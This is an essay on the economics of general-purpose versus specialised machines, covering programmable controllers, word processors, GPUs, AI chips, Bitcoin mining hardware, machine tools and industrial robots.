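Richard Morley, an engineer at Bedford Associates in New England, wrote a 12-page memo on a programmable machine controller on 1 January 1968, and his company had a prototype by March. The company first aimed to replace minicomputers, which took about six months to program for each customer. Many accounts begin with General Motors, whose automatic-transmission division, Hydra-matic, presented its requirements for a "standard machine controller" that May. The controller had to be easy to reprogram, withstand vibration and nearby high voltages, and keep its program through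 a power cut of up to 12 hours. Ball (2015), in *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)*, adds that a third company, Struthers-Dunn, was pursuing a similar idea without knowing of the other two.

Morley's first version was slower than relays. Automation Primer's *Birth of the Programmable Controller* (2017) quotes him as saying that it was far too slow and that its 125 words of memory ran out immediately. A relay responds in about a sixtieth of a second, and many relays can respond at once, whereas a controller has to check its rules in sequence. Because programmability alone was not enough, the engineers had to add specialised hardware, and the version that General Motors received, the Modicon 084, had a separate circuit board for working out the rules.

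The 084 reached General Motors in November 1969, several months after rival controllers from Digital Equipment Corporation and 3I. All three met the requirements, but only the 084 lasted. Its rivals were programmed in Boolean algebra, which plant electricians did not know. The 084 used ladder logic, a form of programming based on the diagrams electricians already drew for relay panels, so they needed little retraining. The 084 also came out two years before the 4004, so factories began replacing relay panels before anybody could buy a microprocessor.

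Early controllers cost $3,500 to $7,000, while a typical minicomputer installation cost about $200,000. The publisher of Control Engineering estimated that factories had installed 2,000 controllers by 1972. The magazine reports that annual sales passed $1 billion a little more than a decade after the first models. Dataquest's *Consolidated Data Base* (1988), a market research report, puts American sales of factory controllers at $364 million in 1983 and $517 million in 1987, a rise of about 9 per cent a year. The world market exceeded $6 billion in 2003, according to Automation World's *World PLC Market Set to Grow* (2004).

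This growth was fast at first but took place over decades. A factory with a working relay panel had little reason to replace it, and the savings depended on how many relays it had and how often it changed its control rules. Electronic Servicing & Technology's *Programmable controller applications* (1980) observed that buyers often chose programmable controllers for benefits other than being programmable. American manufacturers still shipped more than $500 million worth of general-purpose relays in 2005.

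### The end of the dedicated word processor

A dedicated word processor was a machine for typing, editing and printing documents. The first one with a video screen went on sale in 1972, and a Vydec model cost $18,000 in 1973. Haigh (2006) explains in *Remembering the Office of the Future* that by the late 1970s these machines contained much the same hardware as personal computers, but their makers bundled it with software for one job.

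The best-known dedicated word processors came from Wang Laboratories in Massachusetts. Its 1976 system used Intel's 8080 microprocessor, a descendant of the 8008. Up to 14 people could share documents stored on one disk, and menus guided them through each task. The designers wrote the user manual first, then built a machine to match it. By 1982 Wang had just over half the market for systems that linked several users.

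Wang's machines were therefore special-purpose products that contained general-purpose processors. Dedicated word processors were replaced by computers with similar components but a wider choice of software, whereas relay panels had been replaced by a different kind of machine.

Early personal computers were cheap but bad at word processing. A standard Apple II showed only 40 characters on a line and had no lower-case letters. A printer good enough for business letters cost $3,000 to $5,000, which removed much of the price advantage. By late 1981 a detailed comparison found the better programs roughly equal to dedicated word processors, but three of the top four systems were still dedicated machines. IBM launched its personal computer the same year, and its standard screen, keyboard and disks made it much easier to write software that worked on every machine. One popular program, MultiMate,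 closely copied the menus on Wang's dedicated machines, so typists could switch without learning a new system.

In June 1984 Computerworld (1984) was still asking its readers which of the two would do a better job. That turned out to be the dedicated machines' best year. These are Dataquest's figures for the United States:

| Year | Word processors sold | Revenue from word processors | Word processors in use | Personal computers sold | Average price of a personal computer |
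|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 194,600 | $1,550 million | 644,600 | 6.2 million | $1,400 |
| 1984 | 213,500 | $1,618 million | 818,300 | 7.7 million | $1,800 |
| 1985 | 188,100 | $1,455 million | 1,029,100 | 6.4 million | $2,500 |
| 1986 | 111,400 | $764 million | 1,053,600 | 7.0 million | $2,300 |
| 1987 | 19,200 | $124 million | 971,700 | 8.7 million | $2,100 |

Sales fell by 91 per cent between 1984 and 1987, and nearly half of that fall came in 1987. Offices kept the machines they had, so the number in use peaked two years after sales did and had fallen by only 8 per cent by the end of 1987.

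The average personal computer cost more in 1987 than in 1983, probably because businesses were buying better models. But the price of a computer that could do an office's typing well fell. The invented example still applies if we replace its falling price with improving quality. Most word processors did the same job and cost roughly the same, so a computer that was good enough for one office was good enough for many others. The computer could also run a spreadsheet, which made the choice easier.

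Electronic typewriters were special-purpose machines too, yet American sales rose from 1.0 million in 1983 to 4.4 million in 1987. They cost about $560 on average, roughly a quarter of the price of a personal computer. The dedicated word processor failed because of its price, not because it was special-purpose. It still cost about $6,500 in 1987, when a much cheaper machine could do the same work.

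Wang filed for bankruptcy in 1992, according to the Computer History Museum's *Wang Laboratories*. Haigh blames this partly on personal computers, but also on the founder's insistence on family control and a series of ambitious products that arrived years late or not at all.

### Which changes were sudden

In 1971, the 4004 applied to a calculator a design principle that computers had used for over twenty years. Putting a whole processor on one chip was an important step in manufacturing, but at least two companies were close to doing so at the same time, and Busicom had already moved some of the calculator's work into stored instructions.

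Performance on a given task fell at first. The 4004 was slow even by the standards of 1945, and the first programmable controller was slower than relays. Processors then improved enormously but fairly steadily. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that they became about 400,000 times faster between 1971 and 2016, or a doubling about every two and a half years. Custom chips could still be faster and use less energy, and they became more competitive again once general-purpose processors began improving more slowly in the 2000s.

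The cost of adding a small computer to a product also fell without a single dramatic drop. Dataquest's *Microcontroller Forecast* (1988) reports that the average price of microcontrollers, which combine a processor and memory on one chip, fell from $2.99 in 1979 to $2.00 in 1983. The price nearly doubled in 1984, a boom year for the whole chip industry, and was $2.89 in 1987. Yearly shipments rose from 62 million in 1979 to 727 million in 1987, doubling about every two and a quarter years.

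The range of tasks grew one product at a time, as companies wrote software for ovens, keyboards, telephones and printers. Most of these products still did a single job, like the household appliances that each had their own electric motor. Many needed only simple chips. According to Faggin and colleagues, more than half the microcontrollers made in 1995 were still 4-bit devices, about as capable as the 4004 and its companion chips.

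The clearest sudden change was in purchases of dedicated word processors, a market worth $1.6 billion a year at its peak. This change needed no comparable jump in what computers could do. The effect on the whole economy came later. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that computers, software and communications equipment added 0.74 percentage points a year to American growth in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the 4004 went on sale.

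## Graphics and AI chips: generality gained and given up, 1999 to 2026

Graphics chips began as special-purpose machines for drawing, and people later used them for physics, finance and AI. Over the same years, some heavy computing work moved the other way, from general-purpose processors to chips that can do far fewer kinds of work. In about four years, Bitcoin mining went from ordinary computers to chips that perform only one type of calculation.

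### How drawing chips became programmable

To draw a three-dimensional scene, a computer usually builds the objects from triangles. It works out where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen, how much light reaches them, and what colour to give each pixel inside. In 1999 Nvidia, a Californian chip designer, launched the GeForce 256, which it called a graphics processing unit, or GPU. The chip had fixed circuits for each of these stages, so games could give it calculations previously done by the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's ordinary software. Programmers could move a light or choose a surface pattern, but they could not change the formulas the chip used.

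Nvidia's GeForce 3 of 2001 let programmers replace some of those formulas with shaders, short programs that the chip runs for every corner or pixel. Games could now show effects that the chip's designers had not planned, such as rippling water or cartoon outlines. In 2002 Nvidia's rival ATI released a chip whose pixel shaders could handle fractions over a wide range of sizes, which made it accurate enough for some scientific work.

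Researchers then began to express scientific problems as graphics. To add two tables of a million numbers, they stored each table as an image, with numbers in place of colours. They wrote a shader that added the two values at its own position, then had the chip draw a rectangle of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The resulting image was the table of sums. This could be very fast, but a shader could write only to its own pixel, and researchers had to restate every problem in terms of images and triangles.

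In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system based on the language C, and programmers no longer had to present their calculations to the chip as graphics tasks. The programmer writes a function, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it at once on different data. The copies can read and write anywhere in the chip's main memory, and groups of them can share results. CUDA relied on Nvidia's recent move to chips that used one kind of programmable processor for all the shaders.

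Nearly every computer already had a graphics chip, but according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, only the most sophisticated programmers had used one for anything except graphics. CUDA made it easier to use the chips for other work, and the number of applications grew, in fields from manufacturing to weather modelling. Nvidia's own figures for programs that suit its chips range from a 5-fold speedup over a CPU for a plasma simulation to a 34-fold speedup for a simulation of biological molecules.

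Neural networks suited the chips even better. These programs learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Most of the work is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results, and many of these calculations can run at the same time. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best program of the year before. Gamers had paid for most of the chips' development, so the researchers got cheap, fast hardware even though it hadn't been designed for them.

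### Why a graphics chip is both general and specialised

A CPU and a graphics chip use their space differently. Thompson and Spanuth compare two models of the mid-2010s:

| | CPU (Intel Xeon E5-2690v4) | Graphics chip (Nvidia P100) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations at once | 28 | 3,584 |
| Clock speed | 2.6–3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Data moved to and from memory each second | 76.8 GB | 732 GB |
| Wait for the nearest stored data | 5–12 clock cycles | 80 clock cycles |

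The graphics chip can do roughly 40 to 50 times as many calculations a second as the CPU if a job splits into thousands of independent parts. When each step depends on the one before, nearly all its processors stand idle, and the one still working runs at about a third of the CPU's speed and waits longer for data. The graphics chip is therefore more specialised than a CPU, and Thompson and Spanuth say that most software cannot run on a graphics chip at all.

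A modern graphics chip passes Turing's test for universality in principle, because it can repeat instructions, choose between them and write to memory. In practice, speed and programming effort limit what it can do. A Bitcoin mining chip fails the test, because no program can make it do anything but its one calculation. By comparison, a graphics chip is very general, since it can draw a game, simulate a molecule and train a neural network.

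### Google's chip for neural networks

In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its neural networks would need twice its existing data-centre capacity. To avoid that expansion, it designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it announced in 2016.

The first TPU was built around a grid of circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Each circuit multiplied, added and passed values to its neighbours, so the chip could use a number many times after fetching it from memory once. The chip also saved space and energy by working with short whole numbers, which are precise enough for running a trained network. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018) reports Google's finding that the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and graphics chips of the time, and did 30 to 80 times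 as much work per watt.

Later TPUs were somewhat less specialised. Training a network involves many tiny adjustments to its weights, which short whole numbers represent badly, so the 2017 version used a format that covers a much wider range of values. Google also began renting it to customers. Thompson and Spanuth cite a test in which the new TPU trained a translation system eight times as fast as leading graphics chips. But Xie and colleagues cite a comparison with a newer Nvidia chip, on an image-recognition network, in which the TPU only about halved the cost. Nvidia had meanwhile given its own chips circuits for multiplying small tables of numbers, so the two designs were becoming more alike.

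### Bitcoin mining from CPUs to single-purpose chips

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared list of payments. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments and earn new coins. A miner puts a trial number into the block's header, runs the header twice through a scrambling formula called SHA-256, and checks whether the result is below a target. If it isn't, the miner changes the number and tries again. No known method is better than guessing, and each guess is independent of the others, so the work suits chips that do many simple calculations at once.

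Taylor (2017) dates the first public program for mining Bitcoin on graphics chips to September 2010. The program used CUDA. In June 2011 some miners turned to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose internal connections the user can rearrange after manufacture. Chips that could only mine Bitcoin followed in January 2013.

| Hardware | First used for mining | Example | Watts for a billion guesses a second |
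|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | Intel Core i7 | 2,385 |
| Graphics chip | 2010 | AMD 7970 | 419 |
| FPGA | 2011 | Four-chip board | 45 |
| Mining chip | 2013 | Avalon | 9.1 |
| Mining chip | 2016 | Antminer S9 | 0.098 |
| Mining chip | 2025 | Newest machines | about 0.013 |

The first, second and fourth rows use data from Xie and colleagues, and the FPGA and Antminer rows use Taylor's. The last row is based on *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (TheEnergyMag, 2026), which puts new machines in the low teens of joules per trillion guesses. Only the large differences are reliable, because the CPU and graphics chip are newer than the first models miners used, and some rows include more of the surrounding equipment than others.

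The Avalon used about a forty-sixth of the energy of the graphics chip, even though it was made with much older technology, with features of 110 nanometres against 28. That gain therefore came from specialisation. Smaller transistors contributed greatly to the further 700-fold gain since 2013, as the features of mining chips had shrunk to 3 nanometres by 2024. Neumueller (2023) finds in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* that progress has slowed noticeably since 2020 as chipmakers approach physical limits.

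Bitcoin's rules made the switch almost total. The network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks to keep new blocks appearing about every ten minutes, however much computing power miners add. When some miners installed faster chips, the puzzle became harder for everyone, and miners still using graphics chips earned fewer coins for the same electricity. Taylor estimates that if difficulty rose at its average rate, a machine earned more than half of its lifetime coins in its first three months. Miners therefore had a strong reason to buy the newest hardware early, even from companies they had hardly heard of.

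A mining chip has no other use if mining becomes unprofitable. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms and found that they used 98.5 per cent of their power capacity for Bitcoin in mid-2024 and less than 0.5 per cent for high-performance computing, such as AI. High-performance computing earned much more per unit of electricity but needed far more capital. A firm that switched could reuse its buildings and power supply, but it had to buy new computers.

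### Thompson and Spanuth's model

Thompson and Spanuth argue that cryptocurrency mining and AI are early examples of a wider shift away from universal processors. For decades, the next few generations of CPUs could overtake a chip that a company had designed for its own use. Once CPUs improved more slowly, a specialised chip kept its lead for longer.

In their model, a buyer chooses between one specialised chip with constant performance Pₛ and a series of universal chips. Universal performance starts at Pᵤ and grows at a continuous rate r. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does at least as much work over a period of T years:

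∫₀ᵀ Pₛ dt ≥ ∫₀ᵀ Pᵤeʳᵗ dt

Solving the integrals and rearranging gives:

Pₛ / Pᵤ ≥ (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT)

If universal chips improve by 48 per cent a year, r is ln(1.48), or about 0.39. T is the time over which both choices cost the same. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a specialised chip costs $30 million to design and $50 a unit to make, while a universal chip costs $100 in all and lasts four years.

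Suppose a company orders 83,000 specialised chips. Design costs add $361 to each chip, bringing its total cost to $411, about 4.1 times that of a universal chip. The same money would buy successive universal chips for about 16.5 years, so T is 16.5. If universal chips improve by 48 per cent a year, they average about 98 times their starting performance over that period, so the specialised chip must be roughly 100 times faster to be worth buying. If they improve by 8 per cent a year, they average only twice their starting performance, so the specialised chip needs to be only twice as fast.

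The improvement rates come from American government price data, which put the yearly gain in performance per dollar at 48 per cent in 2000–2004 and 8 per cent in 2008–2013. The break-even orders are:

| Speed-up from specialising | Universal chips improve 48% a year | Universal chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
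| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

Rewriting software raises these numbers. At $11 a line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, and rewriting one as large as Microsoft Office would add about $500 million. Once someone had switched, the same expense would discourage them from going back.

The model's exact break-even figures deserve little weight, because it has a serious weakness: it can compare chips over unrealistically long periods. With an order of 15,000, each specialised chip costs 20.5 times as much as a universal one, so the formula compares the two over 82 years. No buyer plans that far ahead, and Neumueller reports estimates of only one and a half to five years for the life of most mining machines. If the work splits easily, the buyer could also spend the same money on 20 universal chips at once. If both kinds of chip last equally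 long, a 100-fold speed-up pays for itself in orders of about 3,000 chips or more, and a twofold speed-up in orders of 200,000 or more, whatever the yearly rate of improvement. Slower progress still favours specialisation, because a specialised design is less out of date by the time it is finished.

The assumed design cost matters as much. Taylor puts the cost of the manufacturing masks for one early mining chip at about $500,000. If that were the whole fixed cost, every number in the table would fall by a factor of 60. Xie and colleagues suggest a simpler test, by which a custom chip probably pays for itself if the yearly bill for the existing computers is at least twice the design cost and the chip at least halves the cost of each calculation. If the chip halved that cost, a company with a $20 million yearly bill would save $10 million a year and recover a $10 million design cost in the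 first year of use.

Some work would stay on universal chips under either test. Thompson and Spanuth mention databases, whose calculations are poorly suited to specialised hardware, and scientists who only occasionally need an unusual calculation. They fear that as large users leave, sales of universal chips will fund less improvement, and the remaining users will be stuck in a "slow lane".

### Custom AI chips in 2026

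AI has moved off the CPU much as Thompson and Spanuth expected, and large technology companies design their own chips. 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese news report on Nvidia's competitors, says that Google and Amazon now sell theirs to other companies and that OpenAI is developing one with the chip company Broadcom. It also cites a count of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs.

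Yet the same report puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, at about 90 per cent. It doesn't specify whether this is a share of chips or of revenue, and a share of sales would leave out the TPUs that Google makes for itself. But it also reports that Google and Amazon spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products. AI has therefore moved to specialised processors without splitting into many kinds of hardware. Nvidia's sales now pay for a new design almost every year, so the cycle of sales funding better designs, which once improved CPUs, now improves a somewhat more specialised chip.

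Custom chips may do better at inference, the running of a model after its training is finished. A company that runs the same kind of model billions of times can give up more flexibility than one still trying out new designs. 财闻's *机构：定制AI芯片或将占据更多AI加速器市场份额* (2026) reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein expect custom chips to gain share for this reason. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's lead as extending further into inference. Bernstein's view is a forecast, so the two don't strictly conflict, but there is little sign yet of a large shift.

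Buyers may want custom chips as much to avoid Nvidia's markup as to gain from specialisation. 财联社 puts the price of a top Nvidia chip at about $30,000 and the company's profit margin at 75 per cent. If that margin applies to the chip, it costs about $7,500 to supply. A company that could make an equally good chip for the same cost would save $22,500 on each. Thompson and Spanuth's 2018 figure for the design cost with the latest technology is $80 million, which the company would recover after about 3,600 chips. A modern AI chip probably costs much more to design, but the largest buyers need far more than 3,600. Thompson and Spanuth's model assumes equal markups on both kinds of chip, so it leaves out the motive of avoiding a markup, which would exist even if a custom chip were no faster.

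### Makimoto's wave

Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer at Hitachi, offered a different account, in which the chip industry swings between standard and custom products about every ten years. He noticed the pattern in 1987, and a British magazine named it Makimoto's wave in 1991. Makimoto (2013), in *Implications of Makimoto’s Wave*, lists the periods:

| Period | Direction | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
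| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches |
| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | Chips for one application |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that users can program or rewire |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Apple's phone and tablet processors |
| 2017–2027 (forecast) | Standard | Highly flexible chips with many functions |

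Makimoto compares the chip industry to a pendulum. When standard chips dominate, companies turn to custom ones to make their products faster, more power-efficient and distinct from competitors' products. They return to standard chips when custom designs cost too much and take too long.

These pressures are real, but the explanation does not require them to reverse every ten years. Wingard (2014), an executive at a chip-design company, thought the wave had stalled in its standard phase from the mid-1990s until about 2010. The labels are also imprecise. Makimoto counts FPGAs as standard because they are identical when manufactured, though each customer then configures them with a different circuit.

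His forecast for 2017–2027 shows the problem. Google, Amazon and others have designed custom AI chips throughout the period, which counts against it. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Other Side Of Makimoto’s Wave* describes a resurgence of custom hardware as the next swing of the pendulum. But a supporter could point to Nvidia's programmable chips and call the forecast correct. If both descriptions fit, the wave predicts very little. Seven periods would also be a small sample, even if everyone agreed on how to label them.

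### Which changes were sudden

The design principle of graphics chips changed in steps between 2001 and 2007, and their range of tasks grew as programmers learned to use each change. AlexNet, for example, came five years after CUDA. By contrast, when a mining operation replaced its graphics chips, the range of tasks its hardware could do shrank to one that same day.

The clearest jump in performance came from giving up generality. In 2012 Butterfly Labs, an early maker of mining chips, took orders for machines that it said would produce 20 to 50 times as many coins per dollar as graphics chips. General-purpose processors were then improving by 8 per cent a year, a rate at which a 20-fold gain would take 39 years. This comparison overstates the gain, because the machines arrived up to a year late and used far more power than planned, but rivals' chips soon made graphics chips unprofitable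 for mining. Google estimated the TPU's gain as equal to seven years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That is less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

The economic effect of AI chips is hard to separate from that of the models that run on them. Bitcoin mining is a simpler case. Its energy efficiency has risen about 180,000-fold since miners used CPUs, and the extra computing power makes the payment list harder to attack. But the improvement has not increased the planned supply of bitcoins, because the puzzle miners solve gets harder as their machines get better.

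## Machine tools and robots: where specialised machines have held their ground

Factories gave up general-purpose machines for faster special-purpose ones long before Bitcoin miners did. A craftsman with a lathe could make parts for almost any product, but manufacturers who needed thousands of identical parts bought machines that each did one operation. Programming later made it easier to switch machine tools and robot arms between jobs, but many machines in large factories still do the same job for years.

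### What a general-purpose machine tool can do

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes a solid material, usually metal. A lathe spins the metal against a cutting tool to make round parts, such as axles and screws. A milling machine moves the metal past a spinning cutter to make flat faces and slots. A skilled machinist can make a pump shaft in the morning and a batch of bolts in the afternoon on the same machine by changing the cutting tool, the clamps and the speed.

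Much of this flexibility comes from the machinist, who reads the drawing, chooses the order of the cuts and measures the result. Operators of punched-card machines supplied the same kind of flexibility by carrying cards from one machine to the next.

Paying for that skill makes less sense when every part is the same. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *Mechanization Takes Command*, describe how work moved from artisans' shops to mechanised factories. A shop almost always had fewer workers than production steps, so each worker did several steps. A factory had enough workers to give each a narrow task, and inventors designed specialised machines that copied particular human actions.

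### The Portsmouth block machines

A Royal Navy ship with 74 guns needed about 1,270 pulley blocks, wooden cases holding grooved wheels that ropes run over. Between 1803 and 1805 the Navy installed block-making machines at Portsmouth that Marc Brunel had designed and Henry Maudslay had built. *The Portsmouth Block Mills* (Coad and Guillery, 2003) counts 45 of them, each devoted to one step of the work.

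To make the case of a block, workers passed a piece of elm through this series of machines:

- A saw cut the wood to size.
- A boring machine drilled a hole for the pin and another to start the slot.
- A mortising machine chiselled out the slot for the wheel.
- A second saw cut off the corners.
- A shaping machine curved the sides of ten blocks at once.
- A scoring machine cut a groove for the rope that held the block.

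The Navy bought three sets of machines, for small, medium and large blocks. Workers could adjust a machine for different sizes within its range, but they couldn't use it to make a chair.

The usual figure for the labour saved is that ten men did the work of 110. *Block-Machinery*, an article in the 1823 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, attributes this figure to a calculation that four men made as many cases as 50 had by hand, and six made as many wheels as 60 had.

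This probably exaggerates the change. The comparison is with hand work, but the Navy's main supplier, Walter Taylor of Southampton, had been using water-powered machinery since the 1780s. The ten men were probably not the whole workforce either. According to Wilson's *Management in the Portsmouth Block Mill, 1803-1812*, pay records from 1812 list up to five men who only sawed elm logs.

The saving in money was smaller, at about £18,000 a year on blocks worth £50,000, or roughly a third, according to the encyclopaedia. The buildings, engines and machines cost about £53,000, and Brunel received about £18,000, so the Navy recovered its money in four years.

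The mill made 130,475 blocks in 1808, but Wilson calculates that its machines could have made about 440,000 a year. Meeting that year's demand took about 155 days' work on the large machines, 92 on the small ones and 83 on the medium ones. Although the machines were specialised, Wilson concludes that one small crew moved between them and that many stood idle at any given time.

The Navy could let machines stand idle because the product hardly changed. The encyclopaedia reports that the machines had needed no alterations since 1808. Coad and Guillery found that block-making continued at Portsmouth, on a shrinking scale, into the 1960s.

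### Transfer lines and the cost of a new engine

Henry Ford's car company started with general-purpose tools and replaced them with specialised ones within about ten years. In 1903 it had only a forge and seven simple machines, including lathes and drill presses, according to Assembly Magazine. By 1914 it had installed 15,000 specialised machine tools for $2.8 million.

Ford's specialised machine tools became a problem when the company replaced the Model T in 1927. The changeover took six months and cost $1 million a day, according to WardsAuto. Some of that loss was due to poor planning, because Henry Ford stopped production before he had a new car ready.

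American carmakers specialised further with the transfer line, a row of dozens of machine tools that each do one operation. When all the tools have finished, the line moves every part to the next tool. WardsAuto's *Tooling Up for Change* gives a typical output of 400,000 to 500,000 parts a year. These lines came to dominate American engine plants in the 1940s and 1950s, but *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000) reports that they couldn't handle even minor design changes. This inflexibility became expensive when carmakers began competing to offer more powerful engines. In the late 1950s they responded with "building-block" lines, which were meant to be easier to alter.

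Twenty years later, changing an engine was still expensive. Taylor (1979), in *Automotive Manufacturing Assessment System*, studied two Ford engine plants in Windsor, Ontario, for the American government. One of them could make 484,000 V-8 engines a year, and a new line for machining the engine block alone cost about $20 million. The study gives typical costs for different kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Cost to the plant |
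|---|---|---|
| Small part | A cheaper valve lever | $2–3 million |
| Group of parts | Aluminium intake manifold | About $25 million |
| New or smaller engine | A smaller V-8 for 1980 | $150–250 million |
| New engine plant | Ford's V-6 plant in Ontario | $533 million |

The valve lever shows why even small changes cost so much. Ford wanted to stamp the lever from sheet metal instead of forging it, and the new lever needed different bolt holes in the cylinder head. Two parallel lines drilled those holes, so Ford had to alter both. It replaced drill bits, tool heads, clamps and gauges, and some tools needed new bases because the holes had moved. The programmable controllers that factories adopted in the 1970s could change the order in which a line's motors ran, but they couldn't reposition a drill.

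The specialised lines still made economic sense at this scale. Carmakers expected tooling to last ten years, long enough for the plant to make about 4.8 million engines. A $200 million changeover would add only about $41 to the cost of each engine, compared with $20,000 for a company making 1,000 engines a year.

Companies that made fewer engines therefore kept more flexible methods. Paxman, a British engine builder, made parts in small batches because it sold few new engines each year, often improved its designs, and stocked spares for many old models. Paxman History's *The Paxman Machine Shops* notes that high-volume manufacturers set up their machines for long runs with semi-skilled operators, which Paxman could not do. Both general-purpose and special-purpose tools thus survived in the same industry.

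### Guiding a tool with a program

Numerical control lets a machine tool follow a list of numbers instead of a machinist's hands. The list was originally stored on punched or magnetic tape. A control unit reads the next position from the list and signals motors to move the tool or the metal. Sensors measure the moving part's actual position, and the motors correct any error.

To cut a sloping edge that rises 10 millimetres over a distance of 30, a milling machine's control unit runs one motor three times as fast as the other, so that both movements finish together. The machine cuts a curve as a series of very short straight lines. A machinist turning two handwheels would find it hard to do this accurately, which is one reason aircraft makers, who needed many curved parts, were interested in automatic control.

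The American Air Force paid for much of the early work. In 1948 it hired the Parsons Corporation to find out whether the idea was feasible, and Parsons brought in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the next year. According to *A Survey of SPS* (1976), MIT demonstrated the first prototype, a converted milling machine, in 1952 and offered its results free to interested companies in 1953.

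Numerically controlled machines went on sale in about 1955. Modern Machine Shop reports that visitors saw only a few at that year's American machine tool show, but that numerical control was one of the main subjects at the 1960 show.

Sales then grew slowly. In the leading industrial countries, numerically controlled machines made up 25 per cent of the value of new metal-cutting machine tools in 1976 and 41 per cent in 1982. They made up only about 5 per cent of the tools in use in the mid-1980s, more than thirty years after the MIT demonstration. The two shares differ so much because the new machines were expensive and factories kept their old ones for decades.

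Switching to a new part also took more than a new tape. Someone had to write and test the program, and the machine might need different cutters and clamps. Numerical control therefore helped most with complicated parts that a factory needed in modest numbers. For hundreds of thousands of identical engine blocks, a transfer line was still faster.

Programmable machines eventually entered mass production of engines. In 2000 Ford closed its Cleveland Engine Plant No. 1 and spent more than $350 million re-equipping it. The plant reopened three years later, and *Flexibility Fuels Ford Facility* (Sprovieri, 2004) reports that it could make more models in half the space. According to American Machinist, the plant could make a small design change in a few weeks, whereas previously such a change could require a shutdown of up to a year.

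American consumer prices were about two and a half times as high in 2003 as in 1979. After adjusting for inflation, the whole refit cost no more than a typical major engine change at Windsor in the 1970s. The plants differed in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that by then flexibility added little to the cost of new equipment, although the Cleveland plant still made only engines. Ford expected flexible plants to save it $2 billion in changeover costs over ten years.

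### Why most robots do one job

An industrial robot is a programmable arm. The first one in regular factory work, the Unimate, began unloading hot metal castings at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. Workers could teach it a different series of movements without rebuilding it, so the arm itself was a general-purpose machine from the start.

Factories worldwide had 5 million robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66, according to one of the federation's *Press Releases*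 (2026). South Korea has about one for every nine.

These figures don't show how often a robot changes jobs. In a typical installation, the arm repeats one task behind a fence, because a fast, heavy arm can injure anyone who walks into its path. It goes to the same points every time, so a fixture has to hold each part in exactly the same place. The gripper at the end of the arm suits a particular part or tool. An engineer has to program the arm's movements and coordinate them with the conveyor and the surrounding machines.

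All this usually costs more than the arm. The federation's 2015 yearbook put worldwide robot sales in 2014 at $10.7 billion, and estimated the market at $32 billion when software, other equipment and engineering were included. On those figures, the robot is about a third of the cost of a working system. The breakdown is old and combines all industries, so the share in any one factory could be very different.

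World of Industries' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of robot installations at $16.7 billion, and Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026) counts about 542,000 installations in 2024. If both figures cover the same year and exclude the surrounding equipment, the average robot cost about $31,000. At the 2014 ratio, the complete system would cost about $93,000.

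If the factory then changes its product, it can keep the arm but may have to replace most of the other $62,000 of equipment and engineering. Halving the price of the arm would reduce the cost of the first system by only a sixth and would not make the switch any cheaper. Better ways of programming robots and locating parts would help much more. The International Federation of Robotics reports that easier programming and integration are already reducing installation costs and attracting new kinds of customer.

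Many factories also have little reason to switch a robot between tasks. A car plant may need the same welds every minute for several years, and moving the robot to another task would stop the line. The owner benefits from being able to reprogram the arm mainly when the plant introduces a new car model, and perhaps when selling the arm second-hand.

### Robots that learn many tasks

Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to reduce the programming that robots need by training one model on many tasks. Such a model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces the arm's movements. Its training data is largely recordings of people operating robots, often several kinds of robot. Many of these models start from a network already trained on text and images.

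In *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025), the American company Physical Intelligence tested whether such a model could control a wheeled robot with two arms in unfamiliar homes. The training data included recordings from about 100 homes and much more material from other robots and the web. The model first chooses a short next step, such as picking up a plate, then produces the movements for it.

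The robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. When that data covered about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. But the tasks were of familiar kinds, such as putting dishes in a sink, and the robot still made mistakes.

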